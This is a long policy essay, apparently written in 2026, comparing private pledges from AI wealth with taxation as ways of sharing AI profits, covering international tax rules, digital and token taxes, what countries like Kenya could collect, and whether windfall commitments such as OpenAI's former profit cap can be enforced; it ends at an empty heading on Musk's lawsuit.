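AI donors can fairly say the test came too early, because most of their wealth was still in shares they couldn't sell. Some money has come since. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving promised $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025), and seven months later it raised this to $1 billion. But it calls the increase a one-off surge, and CGD's researchers say the new philanthropists don't want to just fill the gaps left by governments.

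The episode also reflects badly on governments. The aid collapsed because one government changed its policy. It issued stop-work orders and froze payments, leaving charities little time to adjust. O'Keefe and colleagues' second premise, that governments put their own citizens first, looks stronger after 2025 than when they wrote it. A new tax on AI would raise money for the same government that made the cuts.

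### What only a government can do

A worker who qualifies for unemployment insurance has a legal right to the money and can appeal if an official refuses to pay. She has no such claim on a charity, which may prefer to help someone poorer. That choice is often right by GiveWell's standards, but it means she can't count on the charity's help.

Governments can also insure everybody. If unemployment insurance were voluntary, the people most likely to lose their jobs would be the most eager to join. Premiums would rise, safer workers would leave, and premiums would rise again. A government avoids this by making everyone pay in. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser note that people may value insurance at more than it costs to provide, because it protects them from a sudden drop in what they can afford.

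The cost of supporting displaced workers would quickly exceed what AI donors could pay. If AI put 1% of American workers out of work (about 1.7 million people) and each received $25,000 a year, the total would be about $43 billion a year. The AI commitments would provide $38 billion a year, which would not be enough even if donors spent all of it on these workers. A government can also borrow to cover a bad year, whereas a foundation's assets may have fallen just when people need more help. Gifts of AI shares have one advantage here, because the shares should be worth most if AI companies do extremely well by replacing workers.

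Infrastructure is another job for the state. A national power grid requires legal authority to run lines across private land, rules about who can connect, and decades of maintenance. Donors can pay for parts of such a system or test a new idea. But Reich argues that even the richest can't provide a successful programme to everyone forever, so it has to spread through the market or, more often, through government.

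Under O'Keefe and colleagues' third premise, a distributor could pay a government to do whatever governments do best. World Bank trust funds already work somewhat like this, letting donors reserve money for particular programmes that governments then deliver. But the distributor would have to recognise when a government was the better spender and be willing to give up control, which is a lot to ask of an organisation that exists to give money away. The government might also cut its own spending on the same work by the same amount and use the savings elsewhere. And a legislature can't safely promise people a lifelong benefit funded by a gift that may not come next year.

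A government can also use tax revenue to fund the most effective charities, as the United States did for years with part of its aid budget. Both private givers and governments can choose whether to fund these charities, and events in 2025 gave little reason to hope that governments would.

### Who should decide?

Reich's main objection to large-scale philanthropy would apply even if every donor were as careful as GiveWell. He describes such philanthropy as using private assets to gain public influence, and he thinks any such power in a democracy deserves scrutiny instead of gratitude. The public also helps fund it through tax breaks but gets no vote on how donors use the money.

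One of Reich's examples is Bill Gates, who saw a documentary about a foreign social studies curriculum while exercising and decided to try it in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education while exercising, but nobody has to take them seriously. Parents can vote out a school board if they dislike its curriculum, but they have no similar way to remove a donor.

Berger sees a billionaire's gift as much the same kind of act as a $50 donation, an attempt to make the world better according to the giver's own values, and he thinks Reich leaves too little room for personal freedom. Reich accepts that donors see it this way, but he doesn't think it entitles them to tax subsidies, permanent foundations and little accountability. Reich's argument is stronger, because a billionaire's gift can change what a school district teaches, which a $50 donation can't do.

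Berger's other argument, which is much harder to answer, is that elections give no voice to many of the people philanthropy helps. A child in Malawi who needs a malaria vaccine can't vote in the United States or ask a member of Congress to fund research on it. People who would move to a city if it built more housing can't vote there yet, and animals can't vote at all. A perfectly working American democracy might still neglect all of them. Reich concedes that his theory doesn't carry over easily to global giving, because there is no world government for donors to answer to. He still considers foreign charity worthwhile but second best, because lasting solutions need a capable state in the recipient country.

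Reich and Berger largely agree that donors should take risks that governments won't. Politicians face another election within a few years, and few want to explain why nine of ten experiments failed. Coefficient makes some grants the way a venture capitalist invests, expecting perhaps 1% of them to produce most of the value. Reich wants donors to run long experiments of this kind and then ask a legislature to adopt the ones that work. Berger gave Semafor another example, in which donors pay for technical AI safety work before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators later hire the people who did it.

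The evidence in philanthropy's favour, however, comes from some of the safest grants a donor can make. The figures of $3,500 to $5,500 per life are for programmes that researchers have studied for years. If AI donors mostly fund bold experiments, they will do something governments often neglect, but their grants may not be as cost-effective on average as distributing mosquito nets.

Defenders of philanthropy also point out that real governments fall well short of the ideal. Governments can be slow, and lobbyists can capture them. Reich agrees, but says the answer is to repair public institutions instead of building private ones to replace them. Donors can help with that, for example by funding work to make government more competent. But he warns that the closer donors get to public policy, the greater the danger that they will buy the policies they want.

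Pluralism is perhaps the most common defence of private giving. Thousands of donors with different values will try things that a single government would never approve, and one bad decision does limited harm. Coefficient gives similar reasons for wanting its own field to depend less on any one funder. But AI wealth is too concentrated for this defence to work well. The OpenAI Foundation's board, Anthropic's seven founders and Anthropic itself control more than four-fifths of the $378 billion. The rest comes from employees' donations and the company's matching shares, and roughly 2,600 people will decide where it goes.

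## Which countries would receive the money?

An AI company can have its headquarters in one country, offices and data centres in several others, and customers almost everywhere. Tax rules mostly favour the countries with the headquarters, offices and data centres. A country with only customers may collect little tax on the company's profit, however much those customers spend.

### How countries divide a company's profit

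The rules go back to the League of Nations, which produced the first model tax treaties in 1928 to stop two countries from taxing the same income (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). Lyla Latif, who teaches tax law at the University of Nairobi, points out in taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen* that the negotiators came almost entirely from the United States and Europe, because most other countries were under colonial rule. The negotiators gave priority to the country where a company is resident over the one where it earns its money. Under most treaties today, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, meaning a physical presence such as an office or factory.

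Suppose an American AI company sells $1 billion of subscriptions in Europe through an Irish subsidiary, which pays its parent $900 million for the right to sell the model. If the subsidiary has few other costs, Ireland can tax about $100 million of profit, and the rest goes to the United States. The fee, known as a transfer price, should match what two unrelated companies would agree on, but nobody else sells the same model, so the company has some freedom to choose where its profit appears. If the company also sells $50 million of subscriptions in Bangladesh over the internet, with no office there, Bangladesh typically can't tax any of the profit.

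Digital companies already tend to pay a disproportionately small share of their taxes in the foreign countries where they earn revenue. Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh and no local office, according to Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch also cites a study of six big technology companies that earned nearly half of their $11 trillion in revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024 but booked only 30% of their estimated taxes to foreign governments. Tax havens received a disproportionate part of that 30%. Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, which provides less than half of its revenue, according to Windfall Trust.

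The United States has a case for taxing much of the profit, since the companies developed most of their products there. But poorer countries can least afford to lose revenue through gaps in the tax system. Bajpai reports that tax abuse by companies and wealthy individuals costs lower-income countries $47 billion a year, equal to 49% of their public health budgets. Rich countries lose far more money, but their losses equal only 9% of their public health budgets.

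A country that only buys AI still collects some tax from it. It can charge value-added tax (VAT) on subscriptions, and a local bank that uses AI to become more profitable owes more tax at home. But if a bank in Nairobi replaces its call centre with an American AI service, Kenya loses the income tax on those salaries, and part of the bank's saving becomes profit in California. *The Windfall Clause* raises a related concern, that automation could stop poorer countries from using cheap labour to grow richer, as countries that industrialised earlier did.

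### Following $100 billion of American profit

An AI company that books $100 billion of profit in the United States would owe $21 billion at the federal rate of 21%. It could owe less, because the United States taxes income from certain foreign sales at about 14%, as Armitage and Perez (2026) explain in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*. If half the profit came from such sales, the company would owe about $17.5 billion.

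The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year. The Center for Global Development put American aid disbursements at about $50 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.7% of federal spending. If the government spent the new $21 billion the way it spends the rest of its budget, about $150 million would go to foreign aid, which is 0.15% of the original profit. Before the 2025 aid cuts, when disbursements averaged $75 billion, the amount going to aid would have been about $225 million.

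Even $150 million may be too high, because Congress sets the aid budget separately and doesn't have to raise it when tax receipts rise. It could use the whole $21 billion to borrow less.

Suppose the company had also pledged 1% of its profit, or $1 billion, to be shared equally among everyone in the world. About five-sixths of the world's people live outside the high-income countries, so around $830 million would go to poorer countries, more than five times the $150 million they would receive through the tax. A pledge of 0.18% of profit, shared the same way, would give them as much as the tax.

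Under the Windfall Clause, a signatory owes nothing until its profits reach $126 billion. At $253 billion of profit, it would owe $1.3 billion. If the distributor shared that money equally among everyone, poorer countries would get about $1.05 billion, compared with about $380 million from a 21% tax on the same profit. Shared this way, even the clause's low starting rate could give poorer countries more than a much larger national tax.

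### Taxing digital sales

Many governments have tried to get around the rule on physical presence. A digital services tax takes a small percentage of a large technology company's sales to customers in the country, even if the company has no office there. More than a dozen countries have one, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

Taxing sales is simpler than taxing profit because the government doesn't need to know the company's costs. But a 3% tax on sales takes 7.5% of the profit of a company that keeps 40 cents of every dollar as profit, and 30% of the profit of one that keeps 10 cents. Companies that make a loss still have to pay, which is hard on struggling businesses but means the tax could raise money from AI companies years before a profits tax would.

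The sums so far are small. Kenya introduced a 1.5% tax on foreign digital providers in 2021. It raised $5 million in 2024, which implies taxable sales of about $330 million. Kenya then replaced it with a levy that works out at 3% of sales. Human Rights Watch reports that the two taxes together raised $12 million in a later fiscal year, or about 20 cents per Kenyan.

American retaliation could cost a country far more than that. On 26 June 2026, President Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, and said it would override existing trade deals. His power to do this is uncertain. The Supreme Court struck down many of his earlier tariffs in February, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. But a small exporting country might not want to risk its American market for $12 million. Human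 Rights Watch says US pressure has already led other countries to withdraw similar taxes.

The European Union is better able to resist. António Costa, the president of the European Council, has proposed an EU-wide tax on companies with more than €750 million in global revenue and at least €50 million in Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. Spain, Denmark, Italy and France support a digital tax, but a new EU tax needs every member's agreement, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant. The tax would not directly help poorer countries, since the money is meant for the EU's own budget.

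### The 15% minimum tax

In 2021 more than 135 countries backed a different approach, a two-part deal negotiated through the OECD. Pillar One would let countries tax some of the profit of the largest multinationals with customers there. Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15% on groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. More than 60 countries had implemented the minimum by August 2026, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

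The minimum tax is designed to make havens less attractive, and does little for the countries where a company's customers are. Suppose a company books $10 billion of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. It owes another $1 billion to bring the rate up to 15%. The haven can collect this. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, the money goes to other countries where the group operates. A country that has customers but no branch or subsidiary of the company gets nothing.

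Most leading AI companies now have a partial exemption. The United States withdrew its support for the deal in January 2025, and a year later the OECD announced a "side-by-side" arrangement for groups with American parents. It prevents other countries from collecting the top-up through either of the last two steps. The reason given is that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits adequately (Mayer Brown, 2026). Only the United States qualified when the OECD announced the arrangement, according to RSM. An OECD review due by 2029 could lead to changes (Skadden, 2026).

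The first step, the domestic top-up tax, still applies. Ireland's new finance bill, for example, keeps this tax for American groups while exempting them from the other top-up taxes, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026). An American AI company that books profit in Ireland will therefore still pay 15% there. If it books the profit in a haven without a top-up tax, the United States will generally tax the income at 14% or more. The rates are similar, but in the second case the US government receives the money.

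Pillar One would do more for countries that mainly buy AI. It would let customers' countries tax a quarter of a company's profit above 10% of its sales, with each country's share proportional to the company's sales there. The talks stalled, partly because the United States objected. Bloomberg Law's *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says* (2026) reported renewed interest in April, and in October the participating countries asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work (Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*).

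### A global tax on the most profitable companies

Windfall Trust wants to build on both pillars. Its progressive global corporate tax would set rules only for the largest and most profitable multinationals, and each country would still choose its own rates for other companies. The minimum rate would gradually rise from 15% to perhaps 25%, which is more than many countries charge ordinary companies. The countries where customers are located could tax 30%, 40% or even 50% of the profit covered by Pillar One, instead of 25%.

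If every country taxed the biggest companies' profits at 25% or more, those companies would gain less by moving profits abroad. Windfall Trust cites an OECD estimate that a 15% minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $190 billion a year, and guesses that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion.

That estimate doesn't show how much of the money would go to poorer countries. A higher minimum mostly benefits havens and headquarters countries, for the same reason as the current one. Places like Kenya would gain from the larger share for customers' countries, which is the part the United States has resisted most. The side-by-side arrangement would also have to change, or the new minimum would not apply to many of the companies it was designed for.

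Windfall Trust expects tax experts to be deeply sceptical and says their scepticism would be justified. It presents the tax as a long-term plan that might become possible after a crisis, much as the pandemic made direct payments to citizens acceptable in many countries. That may be true, but a crisis could also make governments less willing to share revenue with each other.

### The UN tax talks

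Developing countries have long complained that the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, writes the international tax rules. In 2022 the African Group, a bloc of 54 countries, brought a resolution to the UN that led to negotiations on a new tax treaty. According to Internazionale's *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (2026), 125 countries voted to start the process in 2024, nine voted against and 46 abstained.

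Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and plan three more sessions before the General Assembly considers the treaty in September 2027. The Assembly can adopt the text by a simple majority, which developing countries easily have, according to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*. Each country will then decide whether to ratify it. The United States has left the talks and says it will oppose the outcome.

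The part of the UN's draft tax rules that matters most for AI is a protocol on cross-border services. It would let a country tax payments for automated digital services that people use there, even if the provider has no office there. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) describes these as services delivered over a network with minimal human involvement, and the draft's examples include search engines and cloud computing. A chatbot subscription would seem to qualify.

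The customers' country could tax a percentage of each payment, up to a maximum rate. A company could instead choose to pay that country's ordinary profits tax on a share of its worldwide profit, based on how much of its revenue comes from the country. This option would protect companies with low profit margins. The draft protocol leaves the maximum rates blank, so nobody can yet say how much it would raise.

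The draft also does not settle what happens to existing treaties. ICTD, a research centre that studies tax in developing countries, finds that treaties already cover 81% of the world's services imports. If the protocol applied only where there was no treaty, it would change little overall. Many European countries want to choose which of their treaties it modifies, and China also wants flexibility. The African Group and India want the main rules to apply to every country that joins, according to PwC.

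Low-income countries are mostly free to tax foreign digital companies already, because treaties cover only 11% of their services imports. The protocol's maximum rates could even reduce the tax they are allowed to charge. Kenya, which is somewhat richer, has no tax treaty with the United States either. The main obstacles for these countries are collecting tax from a company with no local office and withstanding American pressure.

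According to ICTD, the protocol would give companies less reason to pass the tax on to customers, because a company's home country would reduce its own tax to account for what the company had paid abroad. American AI companies probably wouldn't get this relief while the United States stayed out. The treaty might still give participating countries some protection from retaliation, because it is harder to impose tariffs on a hundred countries than on one.

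Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions criticised the treaty's July draft for lacking provisions to tax multinationals fairly. The groups also worry that the protocols rely too much on transfer pricing and existing treaties, which could make the current system harder to replace.

### A tax on tokens

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on AI use that adds a percentage to the bill for tokens and goes to the user's country. At 10%, an AI company that bills a Kenyan user $1 owes Kenya 10 cents, even if the model runs in Oregon. This partly answers Palmer Luckey's objection that people would avoid such a tax by switching to a foreign provider, because the foreign provider would owe it too.

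An AI company could try to pay less by under-reporting how many tokens it had sold. Irwin and colleagues would therefore require the cloud company that runs the model to keep its own records and check the figures in up to three stages:

1. It tries to verify the token count from outside, without seeing how the model works.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
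3. If that fails too, auditors get access to the AI company's own systems.

Researchers don't yet know how to do the first two stages reliably. Models can use reasoning tokens that outsiders never see, and the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. For now, the tax would depend on the third stage, which AI companies are likely to resist because it could expose trade secrets.

The checks may be more complicated than necessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, a tax office can compare it with what customers paid, as it would for VAT, without counting tokens. The count matters if the tax is a fixed amount per token. Irwin and colleagues define the tax as a percentage, but they argue for it partly on the grounds that the amount owed wouldn't fall as models became more efficient. That is true of a fixed amount, but a percentage would raise less if efficiency made AI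 cheaper. A fixed amount would tax the same sentence more heavily in languages that need more tokens to express it, so the paper suggests setting different rates for different languages.

Users could end up paying much of the tax. A student in Nairobi who spends $20 a month on a chatbot might pay $22 instead. Kenya's government would receive the extra $2, but from the student rather than the company's shareholders. A company with large profit margins might absorb some of the tax to avoid losing customers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that higher prices could shut out people who can barely afford AI now, and they want economists to model how much of the tax companies would pass on.

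They would also exempt AI services sold to other businesses, so as not to discourage investment. This leaves a large gap, because the Nairobi bank's spending on AI to replace its call centre would be a business cost and would not be taxed, even though lost jobs like these are a main reason for having the tax. Businesses that run freely available models on their own computers are also hard to tax. The paper suggests finding them through an international register of advanced chips, which would be a major project. It also predicts American opposition and recommends that countries introduce the tax together.

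### What could one country collect?

To compare these approaches, suppose the company with $100 billion of profit has $250 billion in sales, of which 0.1%, or $250 million, is in Kenya. That percentage is roughly Kenya's share of world output. Kenya taxes company profits at 30%.

| Source of money | What Kenya taxes or receives a share of | Amount for Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profits tax, with no Kenyan office | Nothing | Nothing |
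| US tax, with the aid portion divided by population | $150 million of aid | About $1 million |
| 10% token tax, if consumers make a fifth of purchases | $50 million of sales | $5 million |
| Pillar One | $18.75 million of profit | $5.6 million |
| 1% pledge, shared equally worldwide | $1 billion of donations | About $7 million |
| Kenya's 3% levy | $250 million of sales | $7.5 million |
| Pillar One with Windfall Trust's 50% share | $37.5 million of profit | $11.3 million |
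| UN draft, if the company chooses the profits tax | $100 million of profit | $30 million |

The $30 million is an upper limit. The company would choose to pay that much, 12% of its Kenyan sales, only if the alternative tax on payments cost more. If negotiators capped that tax at 5%, Kenya would get $12.5 million.

All the tax figures assume the company pays in full. Kenya's digital taxes have raised only about $12 million from all foreign providers combined, so collecting $7.5 million from one company would be a big improvement. The pledge would be worth nearly as much to Kenya as its own levy, and it wouldn't provoke a tariff. But the pledge is hypothetical, with a fixed rate and an equal share for every person in the world.

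### How global are the real pledges?

Of the largest commitments made so far, Musk's is reserved for American children, and the published terms of the others don't appear to require any spending abroad.

| Commitment | Where the money must go | Signs of where it might go |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Anywhere | At least one founder plans a gift to savings accounts for American children |
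| Anthropic's employee match | Anywhere | Global health charities are preparing for larger donations |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anywhere | The company mentions instability for workers, without naming a country |
| OpenAI Foundation | Anywhere | Health research and protection against AI risks |
| Musk's pledge | United States | American children |

Among Anthropic's smaller commitments, its Bay Area money will stay close to its headquarters, while its work with the Gates Foundation on health and farming is much more likely to help poorer countries. Money spent in the United States can also help people elsewhere. If the OpenAI Foundation pays a laboratory in Boston to develop a better malaria vaccine, most of the benefit will be in Africa.

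The employee match is the most likely to send large sums abroad because some employees have ties to effective altruism, but employees can also choose American recipients, such as universities.

Even a modest share of this money would be large compared with what poorer countries would get from a tax. If they received a third of the possible $38 billion a year, the US government would have to raise an extra $1.8 trillion a year to match it while spending the same share of its budget on aid as it does now. That is about a third of all the revenue it collects. But if every donor followed Musk's example, poorer countries would receive nothing.

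Donors may also have more to gain by giving at home, where their customers, employees and regulators are. O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might share a windfall abroad partly to discourage foreign governments from seizing their local operations. Companies with that motive would favour countries that could help or harm their business. Wiaterek and Snoeij noted in 2025 that India was OpenAI's second-largest market, and suggested that it could use this to demand better terms. Malawi, whose people are much poorer, couldn't make the same demand.

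### Taxing rights or gifts?

Many governments in poorer countries would rather have the right to tax AI companies than depend on their generosity. Claver Gatete, who heads the UN's Economic Commission for Africa, said before the Nairobi session that countries need international rules that let them "tax economic activities taking place within their jurisdictions". In 2023, 20 of 38 African economies collected less than 15% of their output in tax, the benchmark for funding basic state functions.

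A taxing right is a more lasting source of money than a gift. A ministry that expects tax revenue every year can hire teachers on permanent contracts and borrow against future receipts. Money that depends on decisions in another country can stop, as it did when clinics lost American funding in 2025. SAIIA's *Positioning the UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) argues that a fairer division of taxing rights could reduce poorer countries' reliance on expensive debt and unpredictable outside finance.

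Wiaterek and Snoeij report that poorer countries also emphasise sovereignty and control over AI for their own development. They compare benefit-sharing to foreign aid, which powerful countries use to win influence, and warn that the United States and China could use AI in the same way. A company could also gain influence this way, because a health ministry that relies on an AI company's foundation may hesitate to regulate that company or to buy from its competitor.

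Taxing rights also answer part of Berger's point about the child in Malawi who can't vote in the United States, because her parents can vote in Malawi and would have more say over Malawian tax revenue than over a donor's grants. But a corrupt or careless ministry could waste money that a good charity would have spent on mosquito nets.

When governments can't tax foreign companies, they often tax their own people more. Kenya introduced a fuel tax in 2023, and a man in Mathare, a poor neighbourhood of Nairobi, told Human Rights Watch that he sometimes couldn't send his children to school because the tax had raised transport costs. The next year, plans to tax goods such as cooking oil set off nationwide protests. Revenue from AI companies might have made some of these taxes unnecessary, but $12 million a year would have been too little.

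Taxing rights would raise little for the poorest countries because the revenue follows sales, and the poorest people buy the least. Malawi has about 22 million people and roughly a tenth of Kenya's output. If it also had a tenth of Kenya's AI sales, a 3% levy on the same company would raise about $750,000, while an equal share per person of the 1% pledge would bring it about $2.7 million. For Kenya, the levy and the pledge would be worth almost the same. Countries with many paying customers, such as India and Brazil, therefore have the most to gain from new taxing rights. The poorest countries would depend more on gifts as long as their people can't afford much AI.

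## Can a promise or a tax be enforced against a very rich company?

Countries that depend on gifts need to know whether the giver can back out. For an American company, that depends mostly on whether anyone could sue it and what they could ask a judge to order.

### What makes a promise binding

American courts don't usually enforce a promise to make a gift unless the giver gets something in return (called consideration), but they enforce promises to charities more readily. *The Windfall Clause* quotes an example from a standard legal reference work, in which a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two. The donor's estate owes the other three because the university continued its fundraising campaign in reliance on the promise.

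Drennan's *Charitable Pledges* reports that American courts almost always enforce charitable pledges, even if the charity gave nothing in return and hardly relied on the money. Many donors don't know this. Drennan found that about 95% of charities don't mention on their pledge forms that a pledge is legally binding.

But unlike a donor who fills in a pledge form, Anthropic's founders have not named a charity or an amount, and the company describes their pledges as revocable. No charity could show a judge that the founders had promised it anything, or that it was reasonable to count on the money. Members of the public who might have benefited generally can't sue either. A binding promise therefore needs a recipient with the right to sue and terms clear enough for a judge to work out what the company owes.

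| Form of promise | Who can enforce it | What the giver can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Usually nobody | Delay, give less or withdraw |
| Contract with a distributor | The distributor | Dispute the amount, or persuade the distributor to accept less |
| Shares already transferred | The recipient, who owns them | Influence the recipient, or issue new shares that dilute its stake |

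Transferred shares are the safest of the three only if the recipient is independent. Anthropic's transfer to its own Public Benefit Fund gives outsiders nothing to enforce.

A contract can also fail even after a court upholds it. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post from a project on how the clause would work under English law, argues that there is no satisfactory remedy if an AI developer breaks the agreement. A judge can order the company to pay, but the order does little if the company has moved its valuable assets out of the court's reach.

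O'Keefe and colleagues considered several ways a company might avoid sharing its windfall. It might pay out the windfall as dividends before the distributor got its share, but American companies can't legally pay dividends with money they need to cover their debts. It might sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so the distributor would still get a share. They admit that a company with trillions of dollars at stake would probably find loopholes they hadn't thought of.

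### What directors may give away

Directors manage other people's money, so shareholders might object to a very large gift. In Delaware, where many of the biggest American companies are incorporated, a company's gifts must be reasonable. Judges there use the limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide. In the only Delaware case O'Keefe and colleagues found on this point, the court approved a settlement that included gifts to a museum. One side valued the gifts at 7% of the company's net income, and the other at 15% to 17%.

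A windfall clause could require much more than that. The researchers argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the company signs, when a windfall is unlikely. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at about $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion from the options in 2012 and 2013. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but nobody knew in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

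This argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Directors of a company worth more than a trillion dollars can't easily claim that great wealth is a remote possibility. They can protect themselves by asking shareholders to approve the commitment, as Anthropic said it would do for its fund.

If a company that signed a windfall-sharing commitment grows rich and is about to pay, a shareholder might ask a judge to stop it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the judge to refuse, because the distributor is an innocent party with a contract. They cite a dispute over the sale of the energy company El Paso. The judge thought the shareholders would probably win their case but still refused to rewrite the deal, because that would have been unfair to the buyer.

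Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors have more freedom to be generous than directors of ordinary companies. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explains that the directors must balance the company's stated public purpose, the interests of people it affects and the interests of shareholders. The law doesn't set an amount they must give. If they neglect the public purpose, only shareholders can sue them.

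A company can bind itself more tightly by writing a promise into its corporate charter, the founding document that directors can't normally change without a shareholder vote. OpenAI has long said that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and help it instead. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of the company's critics, points out that this promise doesn't legally bind the business because it isn't in the corporate charter.

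A charter can also give an outsider a veto. The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares, and the business can't change its mission without the foundation's written approval. A company with a windfall clause could give the same kind of share to the organization that distributes the money, with a veto over any change to the payments.

### The OpenAI profit cap

The best test of a windfall-sharing commitment so far is the cap on investors' returns that OpenAI adopted in 2019 and dropped in 2025. OpenAI had been a nonprofit since 2015, but it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a company that could take money from investors. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit, according to OpenAI (2019). TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment could return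 up to $1 billion.

This arrangement was much like a windfall clause with a top rate of 100%. It was more than a public statement, because investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns. Only board members with no financial stake could vote on payouts that might conflict with the mission. But OpenAI warned in the announcement that it might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

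The public never learned the full terms. OpenAI negotiated the later caps with each investor, according to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, and Sam Altman apparently said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. A lower cap was good for the nonprofit, but The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within ten years.

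In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to separate the business from the nonprofit, which would have become an ordinary charity with a minority stake. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still intended to remove the cap. In a letter OpenAI published, Altman told employees that a cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

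OpenAI's lawyers gave California's attorney general a more practical reason. They wrote that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* notes an earlier Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since some investors may have refused while others offered more than OpenAI sought. But oversubscription would make it harder to argue that OpenAI couldn't have raised the money with the cap in place.

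### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI couldn't simply cancel the cap, because the right to the excess profits belonged to a charity. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent a year reviewing the recapitalization and hired an investment bank to check whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran a parallel review.

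The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the cap in exchange for its 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, and the warrant for more shares. Apart from that claim, its previous stake was reportedly about 2%. In early 2025, the press had reported that the nonprofit might get only about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimated at 9% to 19% of the company.

The two states also obtained 20 conditions. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business, and its safety committee can stop a model's release. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to give the state 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission. A San Francisco court will hear any disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

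These conditions mostly protect the nonprofit's control and OpenAI's safety work. The California agreement doesn't mention the $25 billion the foundation has promised to spend, and it sets no minimum payout. It also requires notice of big changes but not the state's approval, so an attorney general who objected would have to act within three weeks. The first item on the list commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, which benefits Californians but does little for people elsewhere.

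Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use the powers it kept. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also joined the board of the business, though another was due to leave that board within a year. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), other experts said that details of the deal could revive worries about OpenAI misusing its charitable tax exemptions.

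### Broken promise or better bargain?

Critics can quote Altman himself, who said in 2020 that a successful AGI company might capture an almost unlimited amount of value, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have" (Not For Private Gain, *An Open Letter*). The cap was supposed to prevent that, but OpenAI removed it when the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and a windfall had become much easier to imagine.

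On the other hand, the nonprofit swapped a claim that might never have paid anything for shares that were already valuable. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, emphasised in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the foundation would have major resources before AGI arrives instead of afterwards. The nonprofit also gains if OpenAI does only moderately well, and the new structure may have helped the company raise the money it needed to succeed.

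The right reading depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps, but suppose investors and employees could have received $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit got anything. The table compares what the nonprofit would have received under that cap with the value of a 26% stake. It leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit's small earlier stake and any dilution.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
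|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the new deal is better for the nonprofit until OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion, and much worse after that. If the only possible outcomes were $500 billion and $10 trillion, the cap would have been worth more on average if $10 trillion had more than a 2% chance. The warrant would make up some of the difference at high valuations, but OpenAI hasn't said how many shares it covers. Not For Private Gain said it couldn't fully judge the exchange without those details.

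The nonprofit got a better endowment, but the public lost most of its protection against an extreme concentration of wealth, which is the protection a windfall clause is meant to provide. OpenAI was also easier to hold to its promise than most companies would be, because a charity owned the claim and two attorneys general had a duty to protect it. An ordinary company that wanted to drop a windfall clause might have to persuade only the distributor.

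### Musk's lawsuit

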